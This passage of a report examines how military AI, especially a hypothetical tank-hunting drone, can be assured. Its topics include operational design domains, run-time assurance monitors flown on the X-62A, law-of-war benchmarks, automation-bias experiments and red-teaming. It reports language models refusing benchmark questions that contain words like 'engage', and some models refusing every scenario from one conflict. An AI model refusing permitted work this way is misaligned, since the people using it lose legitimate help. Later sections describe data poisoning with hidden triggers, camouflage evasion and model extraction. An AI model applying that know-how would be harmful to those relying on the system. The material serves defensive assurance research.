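The top claim applies only within the system's "defined scope". Engineers of self-driving cars specify scope more exactly, as an operational design domain (ODD). Claytex's *Understanding Operational Design Domain to create Informed Safety in Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* quotes the definition in SAE J3016, which covers the operating conditions a driving system is designed for, including limits of environment, geography and time of day. A robotaxi's domain might be certain streets in dry weather. The drone's might be open country in daylight, without snow, with wind below 10 metres per second and no farm tractors nearby.

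A narrow domain requires less testing. If the drone may operate in only one combination of terrain and weather, testers can run all their trials in that combination instead of dividing them among ten, but the commander can't use the drone in any other conditions.

The University of Warwick (2024) reports that the operational design domain (ODD) has spread beyond roads and is widely used in aviation and shipping. In Britain, the main directive on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024). *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises it as requiring teams to ensure that AI performs reliably within its ODD, monitor it continuously, and include its particular risks in the wider safety case. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) recommends that early machine-learning models in aircraft stay fixed after training and work within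 a defined domain. An American defence webinar, DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), lists the operational domain among the things to settle when certifying AI mission software.

None of this guidance reports how well a fielded weapon stayed within its domain. The closest public evidence comes from tests in which software kept a modified F-16 within a set area and altitude range. Those limits suit software because an aircraft can measure its position and altitude. It would be much harder for a drone to confirm that no tractors are nearby, or to detect that snow has changed a tank's appearance, because it would have to rely on the kind of learned model whose limits are in question.

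### The list of things to remember

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products. It grew out of an event in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman describes it as a list of all the "Did you think of that?" items, such as lightning hitting a moving car or black tyre tread lying on fresh black tarmac.

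The standards company UL says that UL 4600 prescribes the topics a safety case must address. It covers light uncrewed aircraft as well as road vehicles. According to the scope statement of the 2023 edition, the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, and the lists of prompts are incomplete. A team can therefore cover every topic and still have an unsafe product. Car makers still work with the standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) recommends it because older car standards, which deal with faults and functional shortcomings, are not enough for highly automated driving.

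There seems to be no public report of a military programme trying UL 4600. The nearest link is Edge Case Research, whose chief executive was a guest speaker at the 2018 event and which now has a defence division. But in *Model-Based Systems Engineering*, the division's head, Fratrik, bases the safety work for military ground vehicles on MIL-STD-882E. UL 4600's prompts could probably help a weapons team find hazards, but nobody has published evidence that they do.

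### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Run-time assurance has a much stronger military record. A complicated controller stays in charge while simpler software monitors it. If the aircraft is about to break a safety limit, the simpler software changes the controller's command or takes over.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

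The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. These rescues are strong evidence for the method, although Auto GCAS was monitoring human pilots rather than AI.

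The monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The monitor therefore repeatedly predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre started now. The situation is safe only if the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout the manoeuvre and end in a state from which it can continue safely.

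Auto GCAS switches fully to its backup. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version that mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β*h*).

Here *h* is the safety margin that would remain if the backup started now, counted as zero if it is negative, and β controls how sharply the software intervenes. If *h* is measured in seconds and β is 0.2, the backup has about 2 per cent of the control when *h* is 20 seconds, 37 per cent at 5 seconds, and all of it at zero.

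In September 2024 the team flew this software on the X-62A, a modified F-16 for testing autonomy, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilot tried to leave a permitted area and an altitude band of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, and to push the load on the aircraft outside a range of 0.2 to 4 g. Over five flights and 14 test points, the software kept the aircraft inside the area and the altitude band. The load went over its limit by fractions of a g because the team's model of how the controls respond was simpler than the real response. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit.

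Fourteen successes are weak statistical evidence. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, they rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent. Most of the assurance has to come from the mathematical proof, which applies to a simplified aircraft, modelled as a single point flying in still air. Singletary and colleagues argue from work on other robots that such guarantees carry over in practice. For the tank-hunting drone, the omission of wind would be the same defeater that broke the third subclaim.

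The pilot in these flights was also human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes similar protection around a neural-network controller, but in a simulation of the X-62A, where tuning the parameters of the paper's controller prevented violations. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test with a neural network. The plan included separate tests of the protection with a scripted controller, and a safety pilot ready to take over at any time.

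AI has flown the X-62A in other tests, including mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. An official quoted by AFRL credits the aircraft's safety trip system with letting the team fly an AI agent, update it and fly the new version within hours.

The boundary monitor solves part of the retraining problem because it stays the same when engineers retrain the drone's recognition model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not verify the monitor again each time they change the controller it watches. The evidence that the drone stays in its area would still hold after the update.

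Run-time assurance would not provide evidence that the drone attacks the right things. Engineers can write a simple, checkable rule for position, height or speed, but not for whether an object is a tank. A second recognition model could act as a monitor, but it would be as hard to verify as the first. Run-time assurance also needs a safe fallback. The drone can break off its attack, but a ship's gun that stops firing at incoming missiles leaves the crew less safe. Hobbs and colleagues say the method should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

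The Air Force still keeps a person as a further safeguard. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that F-16s with a new autonomy kit are flying with a human "on the loop", who supervises the software and can step in.

### What a completed questionnaire adds

Johnson, who led the CDAO's responsible AI work, described the RAI Toolkit in 2025 as a means of "documenting an assurance case". The toolkit can supply much of that case, because a team that has worked through SHIELD has written down the intended use, the owner of the risks, the source of the training data and a list of concerns. Each concern is a defeater that somebody has to answer. Empty fields are also useful, because a reviewer can see from them where nobody has looked.

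A questionnaire can show that the team considered a hazard, but not how often the hazard occurs. Suppose two drone teams both write that wind may carry their aircraft over the boundary, and both record a larger turning margin as the remedy. Their forms could be identical even if one drone then crosses the boundary in 1 flight out of 10 and the other in 1 out of 10,000. Only flights, or a calculation that flights have confirmed, would reveal the difference in crossing rates.

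One way to judge evidence is to compare how probable it would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Thirty clean flights at the boundary have a 74 per cent chance of happening if the drone fails once in a hundred attempts, but only a 4 per cent chance if it fails once in ten. That result is therefore about 17 times as likely with the better drone. A conscientious team could complete the questionnaire for either drone, so a completed form does little to distinguish them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, which uses measures of this kind to grade evidence.

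The form is much more useful if each answer links to a test report. "Yes, the team tested in wind" is only a claim until it is linked to evidence, such as a record of 300 flights with dates, wind speeds and distances from the boundary.

### Believing one's own case

The best-known weakness of assurance cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls this a natural concern because the people who write a case are trying to support the system. They look for and find evidence that it works. Those who write a weapon's case may also work for the company that hopes to sell it.

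A British military safety case has already failed in this way. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed its most serious dangers. Critics of commercial AI add that the term "safety case" has become looser. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of redefining it.

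Outside reviewers are a good defence, but *Assurance 2.0* notes that they usually come in only occasionally, and mostly near the end. By then the drone's designers have fixed the turning margin and the programme has a delivery date. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case's authors to search for defeaters from the start and record the search in the case, as safety engineers record hazards in a log. They also propose a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. For the drone, a second team would try to show that it will attack outside its area, and would probably start with false satellite signals. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* goes further and lists personal bias as a defeater that the case's authors have to answer.

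These remedies take time, and people can overdo them. *Assurance 2.0* also warns against excessive caution, which fills cases with unnecessary evidence and can lead reviewers to reject good systems. No team can prove that it has found every defeater, so officials still have to judge when the team has searched enough.

Software may make objections easier to find. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes an early attempt to have a language model write them, and today's models are far more capable. A model could probably suggest the tailwind to the drone team within seconds, but the team would still have to take it seriously and fly the drone on a windy day.

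## Do civilian AI tests suit systems that apply lethal force?

An assurance case for a weapon has to distinguish the harm the weapon is meant to cause from the harm it must avoid. Civilian tests do not provide a way to do this, because they treat harm to people in general as the thing to prevent. Armed forces use the law of war to make this distinction.

### Three rules and the NIST characteristics

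Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may deliberately attack enemy fighters and equipment but not civilians. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues point out in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that this rule is first of all a permission. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attackers anticipate. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce the danger to civilians, such as checking the target again or waiting until a street is empty.

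Lawyers apply these rules by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes this "reasonable commander" test as common ground between American, British and NATO policy. Under this test, the number of civilians a strike kills doesn't determine whether it was lawful. Software testers, by contrast, usually compare an output with an answer they already know to be correct.

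| Rule | What a civilian test can measure | What a person has to judge at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Valid: how often the software takes a lorry for a tank. Fair: whether it does so more often in one province | Whether this lorry is carrying shells, or this soldier is surrendering |
| Proportionality | Valid: how close forecasts of civilian deaths come to the real numbers | What the attack is worth, and how many deaths would be excessive |
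| Precautions | Safe and resilient: whether the abort link works | Whether there is time to wait or look again |

Validity tests are most useful for assessing distinction, but even there they measure how well a model recognises appearance, not legal status. A farm lorry can become a lawful target when it carries shells to the front, and a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, even though the uniform is the same. A model could therefore identify every vehicle type correctly and still recommend unlawful attacks.

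Fairness tests don't suit these systems well because the law protects each civilian, regardless of how other groups are treated. Suppose the recognition aid mistakes 2 per cent of farm lorries for military vehicles in one province and 6 per cent in another. Engineers could close the gap by making the software worse in the first province, which would improve the fairness score even though more farmers would die. Comparing the error rates is still useful because it shows the team where it needs more pictures.

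"Safe" is even harder to test. If a team rewrote NIST's definition so that a safe weapon endangers only people it may lawfully endanger, a tester would need a legal judgement about each attack before scoring it.

Proportionality depends most on the circumstances at the time of the attack. Suppose an attack on a bridge would probably kill 15 civilians. The attack may have great military value if an enemy brigade is about to cross, and almost none once the brigade has gone. The bridge looks the same in both cases, so nobody can label a picture of it with the right answer about proportionality. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, argues that cheaper machine prediction makes good data and clear human judgement more valuable. A program might forecast the 15 deaths accurately, but a person still has to decide whether that is too many given the attack's military value.

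### Exams in the law of war

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *ARMOR 2025* that the usual civilian safety benchmarks cover topics such as toxic language, misinformation and bias but leave out the rules for military operations. To test language models on these rules, they wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US military's law-of-war, rules-of-engagement and ethics documents. The best models, most of them now well out of date, answered about 95 per cent correctly, and the worst answered 81 per cent correctly.

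Those scores show less than they seem to. One question describes an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant advantage, then asks for the main constraint. The correct answer restates the proportionality rule, so the question doesn't test whether a model can judge if the attack is lawful. Another question is about who must reply to an enquiry about an officer's financial disclosure.

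Johns and colleagues also counted every refusal as a failure. Some models refused questions containing words such as "engage" or "hostile intent", apparently because of their violence filters. A civilian tester might well score the same refusal as safe behaviour.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which nine models recommended actions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where a legal constraint applied. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, complied at 31 per cent. DeepSeek's V3 had answered 94.8 per cent of the questions from Johns and colleagues correctly, while the later V3.2 complied in 82.2 per cent of cases in *WARBENCH*. The two tests are scored differently, so the gap is only suggestive, but reciting a rule is probably easier than following it in a confused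 situation.

The closed commercial models refused all the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union. The violence was similar, so refusals were a poor guide to legal caution. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to make it smaller and faster, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent, so a good score for a full model is not evidence about the compressed version on a soldier's computer.

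The marking also has a weakness, because the three language models that did it were among the nine being tested. They applied checklists that three military lawyers had made from rules such as proportionality, based on past cases. Today's stronger models would probably score higher, but they would still be matching a checklist that lawyers drew up in advance.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

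In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made a broader case against using commercial AI evaluations in defence. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. In Starr's view, technologists estimate the size of a risk, and society decides through its institutions how much to tolerate. He thought it was a mark of an autocratic society for technical experts to make that decision themselves. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

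Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over the second job, and that using three engineering terms more loosely has helped them do it. In safety engineering, a safe system does not cause unacceptable harm to its surroundings, even when it does exactly what its designers intended. AI companies often use "safety" to mean alignment, which is whether a model follows human intentions, or to mean limits on its dangerous capabilities. By the alignment standard, a drone that attacked the wrong lorry on a careless operator's orders might count as safe.

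A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a limit that has already been set. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind described using the case to set that limit. Other company safety cases are supposed to show that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they give no numerical limit and do not define catastrophe. In computer security, red-teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one, but in AI it has come to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting its safeguards.

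Khlaaf and Myers West object to general benchmarks by comparing them with aviation certification. Regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and there is no general test that certifies all vehicles. By the same reasoning, a high score on puzzles cannot show that a model selects targets well. They criticise Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's former study group on generative AI, for evaluating capabilities in this general way. They fear that officials responsible for risk will see familiar terms and approve systems that have not met established standards. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and armed forces to keep those standards in the meantime.

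Some parts of this argument apply to the RAI Toolkit better than others. Khlaaf and Myers West never mention the toolkit, although they dismiss "responsible" and "trustworthy" frameworks in general as hollow. Their complaint about vocabulary and benchmarks mostly doesn't apply, because a team using SHIELD writes down one intended use, tests the system on its operational hardware, and asks friendly experts to try to break it. Their complaint about thresholds applies much more, because DAGR lets whoever is in charge set the acceptable level of risk, though that will usually be a public official rather than an AI company.

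Their account of the history also seems too simple. Nuclear power supports it, but a standards body, not a legislature, wrote the safety integrity levels they offer as an example of proper thresholds, and the Pentagon itself wrote MIL-STD-882E. According to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, US Army doctrine lets commanders decide how much risk is acceptable in targeting. Congress could set tighter limits, and some senators have begun to propose them, but Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, find important gaps in the senators' proposals.

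A deeper difficulty in applying Starr to weapons is that, unlike people who live near an American reactor, farmers under an American drone's flight path cannot vote for the government that regulates the risk to them. Even a fully democratic decision could therefore set a very lenient limit on that risk. The law of war partly makes up for this, because it protects foreign civilians whatever voters think.

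Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard for judging military AI. They explain that the older risk literature did not use this standard because no worker could replace a reactor. They add that AI fails differently and less predictably than people do, and that flawed comparisons with humans have already been used to excuse unreliable self-driving cars.

This is a good warning about averages. If crews wrongly attack 20 of every 1,000 targets and a drone wrongly attacks 10, the drone has the lower error rate, but all ten of its mistakes may fall on one village whose tractors look like armoured vehicles, while the crews' mistakes may be scattered. The warning is a weaker reason for leaving human crews out of the comparison altogether. A commander who rejects the drone will often send a crew instead, and the duty to take feasible precautions seems to favour whichever option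 endangers fewer civilians. Officials need an absolute limit to decide whether a weapon is tolerable at all, and a comparison with human crews to decide whether it is better than the alternative.

### The case for using AI sooner

Advocates of military AI can point to how badly people sometimes perform without it or when they reject its advice. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Joseph Votel, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign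 against Iraq, accepts AI that supports the decisions leading to a strike but distinguishes it from AI that controls those decisions.

Civilian tests are unusually well suited to "minimally-just autonomy", a proposal by Australian researchers. As The Cove describes it, weapons would carry software that learns to recognise protected objects and signals of surrender, and avoids attacking those objects or anyone surrendering. If the software could only call off attacks, its failure to recognise a hospital would put civilians in no more danger than using the same weapon without it, provided that nobody relaxed the other checks. Testers could measure the software's misses and false alarms without judging the value of any attack.

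The argument that slow assurance leads to more deaths follows from these hopes. If a new targeting aid would save four civilians a month, 24 more civilians would die during six months of extra testing. But the same delay would save 24 lives if the aid killed four more civilians a month than the old method. Advocates of faster assurance therefore need some evidence that a system saves lives before they can estimate how many would be lost by waiting for more evidence.

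There is little public evidence so far that AI targeting reduces harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American AI targeting did so in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, although the timing alone does not show that AI was the cause. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. This is one engineer's interpretation, not an official finding about the strike's cause.

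A more accurate tool could still increase total harm. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, observes that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back because they could not find or strike every target. He contrasts a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that might produce 50 in a day. Suppose software halves civilian deaths per strike from two to one, but the force carries out 1,000 strikes instead of 100. Civilian deaths would rise from 200 to 1,000, even though every strike might be lawful.

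None of the NIST characteristics covers the number of attacks a tool makes possible. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest changing the law, for example by presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky concedes that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. An army intent on destruction might also cause just as much without AI.

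### When a person approves the target

In decision support, the software's errors cause a wrongful strike only if people fail to catch them. Automation bias makes people more likely to miss these errors. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

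Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and had done better during practice.

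Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion by far the bigger problem. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include cadets who were already right, received AI advice that matched their answer, and kept it. Kahn and colleagues describe the sample as rounds in which the AI's advice contradicted a person's first answer. But the sample has 516 rounds, and 236 cadets, each with five easy rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce only about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind.

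Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. The "tested" adviser was wrong just as often, so in this experiment the label was no guide to accuracy. This matters for assurance because soldiers who respond to such labels need them to be backed by real testing.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to machines, but willingness to approve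 a strike doesn't show how well someone can spot a wrong target. A reader of *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, also wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching.

The Australian experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues measured how often cadets made mistakes when deciding whether to shoot. The cadets watched short films of a person approaching friendly troops. Some films carried a correct AI-style label, some a wrong one and some none. In one round, 54 cadets saw clear pictures and 77.6 per cent of their decisions were correct. In the other, 27 different cadets saw blurred pictures and 69.4 per cent were correct. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. However, the samples were small, and the cadets had about 20 seconds for each film, which some found too long to feel urgent.

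Many of the Australian cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, and wrong labels were as common as right ones. These experiments may understate the danger from a useful military system, which would be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies that found the bias had used online workers with little reason to check the AI.

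A test of the model alone can mislead because the crew may catch fewer mistakes as the model improves. Suppose a recognition aid wrongly marks 2 of every 100 targets and the crew catch 60 per cent of its mistakes, so 0.8 wrong targets per 100 get through. Engineers then improve the aid until it wrongly marks only 1 in 100. If the crew relax and catch only 10 per cent of the mistakes, 0.9 wrong targets per 100 get through, slightly more than before, even though the model's error rate has halved.

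*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that an organisation measure the missing figure by quietly planting mistakes in the AI's advice and recording how many its staff catch. A targeting cell could do this in exercises, for example by marking an ambulance as a missile launcher. The drills would have to continue after the system is fielded.

Tests would also have to reproduce the time pressure of real operations. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and 30 seconds for legal advice. An ally's model has recommended the strike with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander cannot audit the model, and the score does not show whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The article suggests, among other things, that the legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence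 independent of the AI.

How long operators take to review targets in practice is disputed. Journalists at +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli personnel using the Lavender system in Gaza approved targets after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders chose to accept. If so, the level of confidence commanders accept deserves as much scrutiny as how carefully operators review targets.

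Even a careful operator can check only what the software shows. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the machine's choice, from software that removes options before the commander sees them. The experiments with cadets could not detect the second problem because they presented every case for a decision. Testers could look for it by having analysts draw up their own target list from the same raw intelligence and comparing it with the software's. This would take far longer than scoring only the software's list.

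## Do civilian AI tests hold against an adaptive enemy?

A failure rate measured in civilian tests is useful as long as future inputs resemble the tested ones. In war, an enemy looks for inputs that make the software fail and then supplies more of them. The rate may still be correct for the test inputs, but it no longer predicts how often the software will fail in the field.

### How an opponent changes the failure rate

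Suppose the drone's recognition aid labels 9,900 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and the 100 it gets wrong all show tanks under one kind of netting. The aid will remain about 99 per cent accurate in use as long as this netting is as rare as it was in the test. But if the enemy learns of the weakness and covers every tank with the netting, the aid will miss them all.

An enemy usually controls only some of what the drone sees. If it can make the aid fail in a share *q* of encounters, and the rest resemble the test pictures, the error rate is

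*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.01.

An enemy that controls a tenth of the encounters therefore raises the error rate from 1 per cent to 10.9 per cent.

The enemy first has to find a disguise that works. If each disguise it tries has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, it needs 69 tries for an even chance of success and 299 for a 95 per cent chance. A tester also needs 299 trials without a failure to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, and has to start again after the system is retrained, while the enemy can keep using a successful disguise until somebody notices.

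Ranking aids by accuracy can also favour the wrong one. Suppose a second aid is only 97 per cent accurate, but its failures come from random blur that nobody can produce on demand. A civilian buyer would reasonably choose the first aid, but the second would be far better against an enemy with plenty of netting.

The enemy's ability to fool AI is also limited. A tank's disguise must still let it drive and shoot, and its crew may never learn whether the disguise was the reason a drone flew past. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, cautioned that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they had full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. These attacks may work less well on a battlefield, with its mud and smoke.

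### Four threats and the civilian questions

NIST's discussion of "secure and resilient" systems covers some of these threats by name and others only in general terms. The toolkit's questions are more practical.

| Threat | Possible effect on the drone | NIST's "secure and resilient" | What a team considers in the toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and camouflage | It misses a tank or attacks a decoy | Inputs designed to make a model fail | Tests with deliberate attacks; warnings about unfamiliar pictures |
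| Jamming and loss of navigation | It loses its operator or miscalculates its position | The general aim of withstanding adverse events and failing gracefully | Tests on operational hardware; a way to switch the system off |
| Poisoned data | It works normally until it meets a condition the attacker chose | Data poisoning | Who collected and labelled the pictures; tests for poisoned data |
| Compromised supplier | Someone alters or steals the model before delivery | Theft of models and data; the Govern function covers suppliers | Access to audit the model; a record of each version |

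These questions are sensible, but the answers can be misleading. For example, a team may have a procedure for switching the drone off that depends on the radio link the enemy is jamming.

Poisoned data is particularly hard to detect with an accuracy test. If the attacker's chosen condition appears in none of the 10,000 test pictures, a poisoned model and a clean one can both score 99 per cent. Adding more pictures of the same kind won't reveal the difference. Records of where the data came from may help, as may software that monitors for abnormal behaviour. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) suggests simulating a hidden fault to check that the software detects it. It also predicts that the Air Force will depend on cyber defences that keep attackers away from its data and stop them from querying its models. Limiting queries would give attackers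 fewer chances to find a disguise that works.

The Pentagon has firmer rules for operational testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, to include data poisoning, evasion and other counter-AI techniques. It also refers testers to the RAI Toolkit for details of the five ethical principles, so a test plan has to cover both the civilian-derived questions and the attacks. Testers must keep one set of test data hidden from the developers and include examples unlike the training data. Hiding the data stops developers from tuning a model to the test, but the hidden set is still a fixed sample and can't adapt to the model as an enemy would.

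The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the test procedures for them are not mature. Its glossary also defines "extraction" oddly, as retrieving information from data "using AI techniques", which is an ordinary use of AI. Security specialists generally use the term for stealing a model or its training data by querying the model. The manual lists extraction among the attacks to test, so a programme that followed the glossary literally could fail to test for this kind of theft.

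### Clinicians as a red team

The CDAO's best-documented red-teaming exercise was in military medicine. In autumn 2024 more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three popular language models as clinical note summarisers and medical advice chatbots. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* describes an earlier exercise, in spring 2024, that offered a bounty.

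The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the medical exercise with the CDAO. The volunteer participants used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to demographics, but would say little more about the findings and did not name the models (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare*, 2025). The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, and to write a playbook for similar exercises elsewhere in the department.

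The figure of 800 is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If 200 people had each held ten conversations, 800 findings would mean a problem in up to 40 per cent of them. If they had each held 100, the figure would be up to 4 per cent. The public accounts also omit how serious the findings were and how many were fixed.

This was a good way to find faults that doctors would meet in ordinary work. It was a weaker test of security because the participants were told to simulate realistic medical situations, and a clinician asking for advice behaves very differently from a foreign intelligence service trying to corrupt the records.

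### A red team for vehicles and drones

DARPA is trying to build the more hostile kind of test. Its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) will assemble a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown". In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective bidders that operational AI red-teaming did not exist, and that the Pentagon had no suitable test grounds for it and no guidelines for certifying the teams.

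SABER's red team can combine physical deception, attacks on the AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. Bastian told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the links between them.

In the first exercise, the developers try to increase a ground vehicle's average speed over difficult terrain, and the red team tries to reduce it. In the second, a drone has to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission. Electronic warfare cuts off or takes over the operator's control, and the red team then misleads the software flying the drone. This sequence is realistic because armed forces are adding autonomy to drones partly to overcome jamming, which gives the enemy the new option of deceiving the software.

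Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The first experiment sets a baseline for the red team's effectiveness, *R*. The targets for the next three are increases of 10, 20 and 40 per cent over that baseline. The formula is

*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*),

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1.

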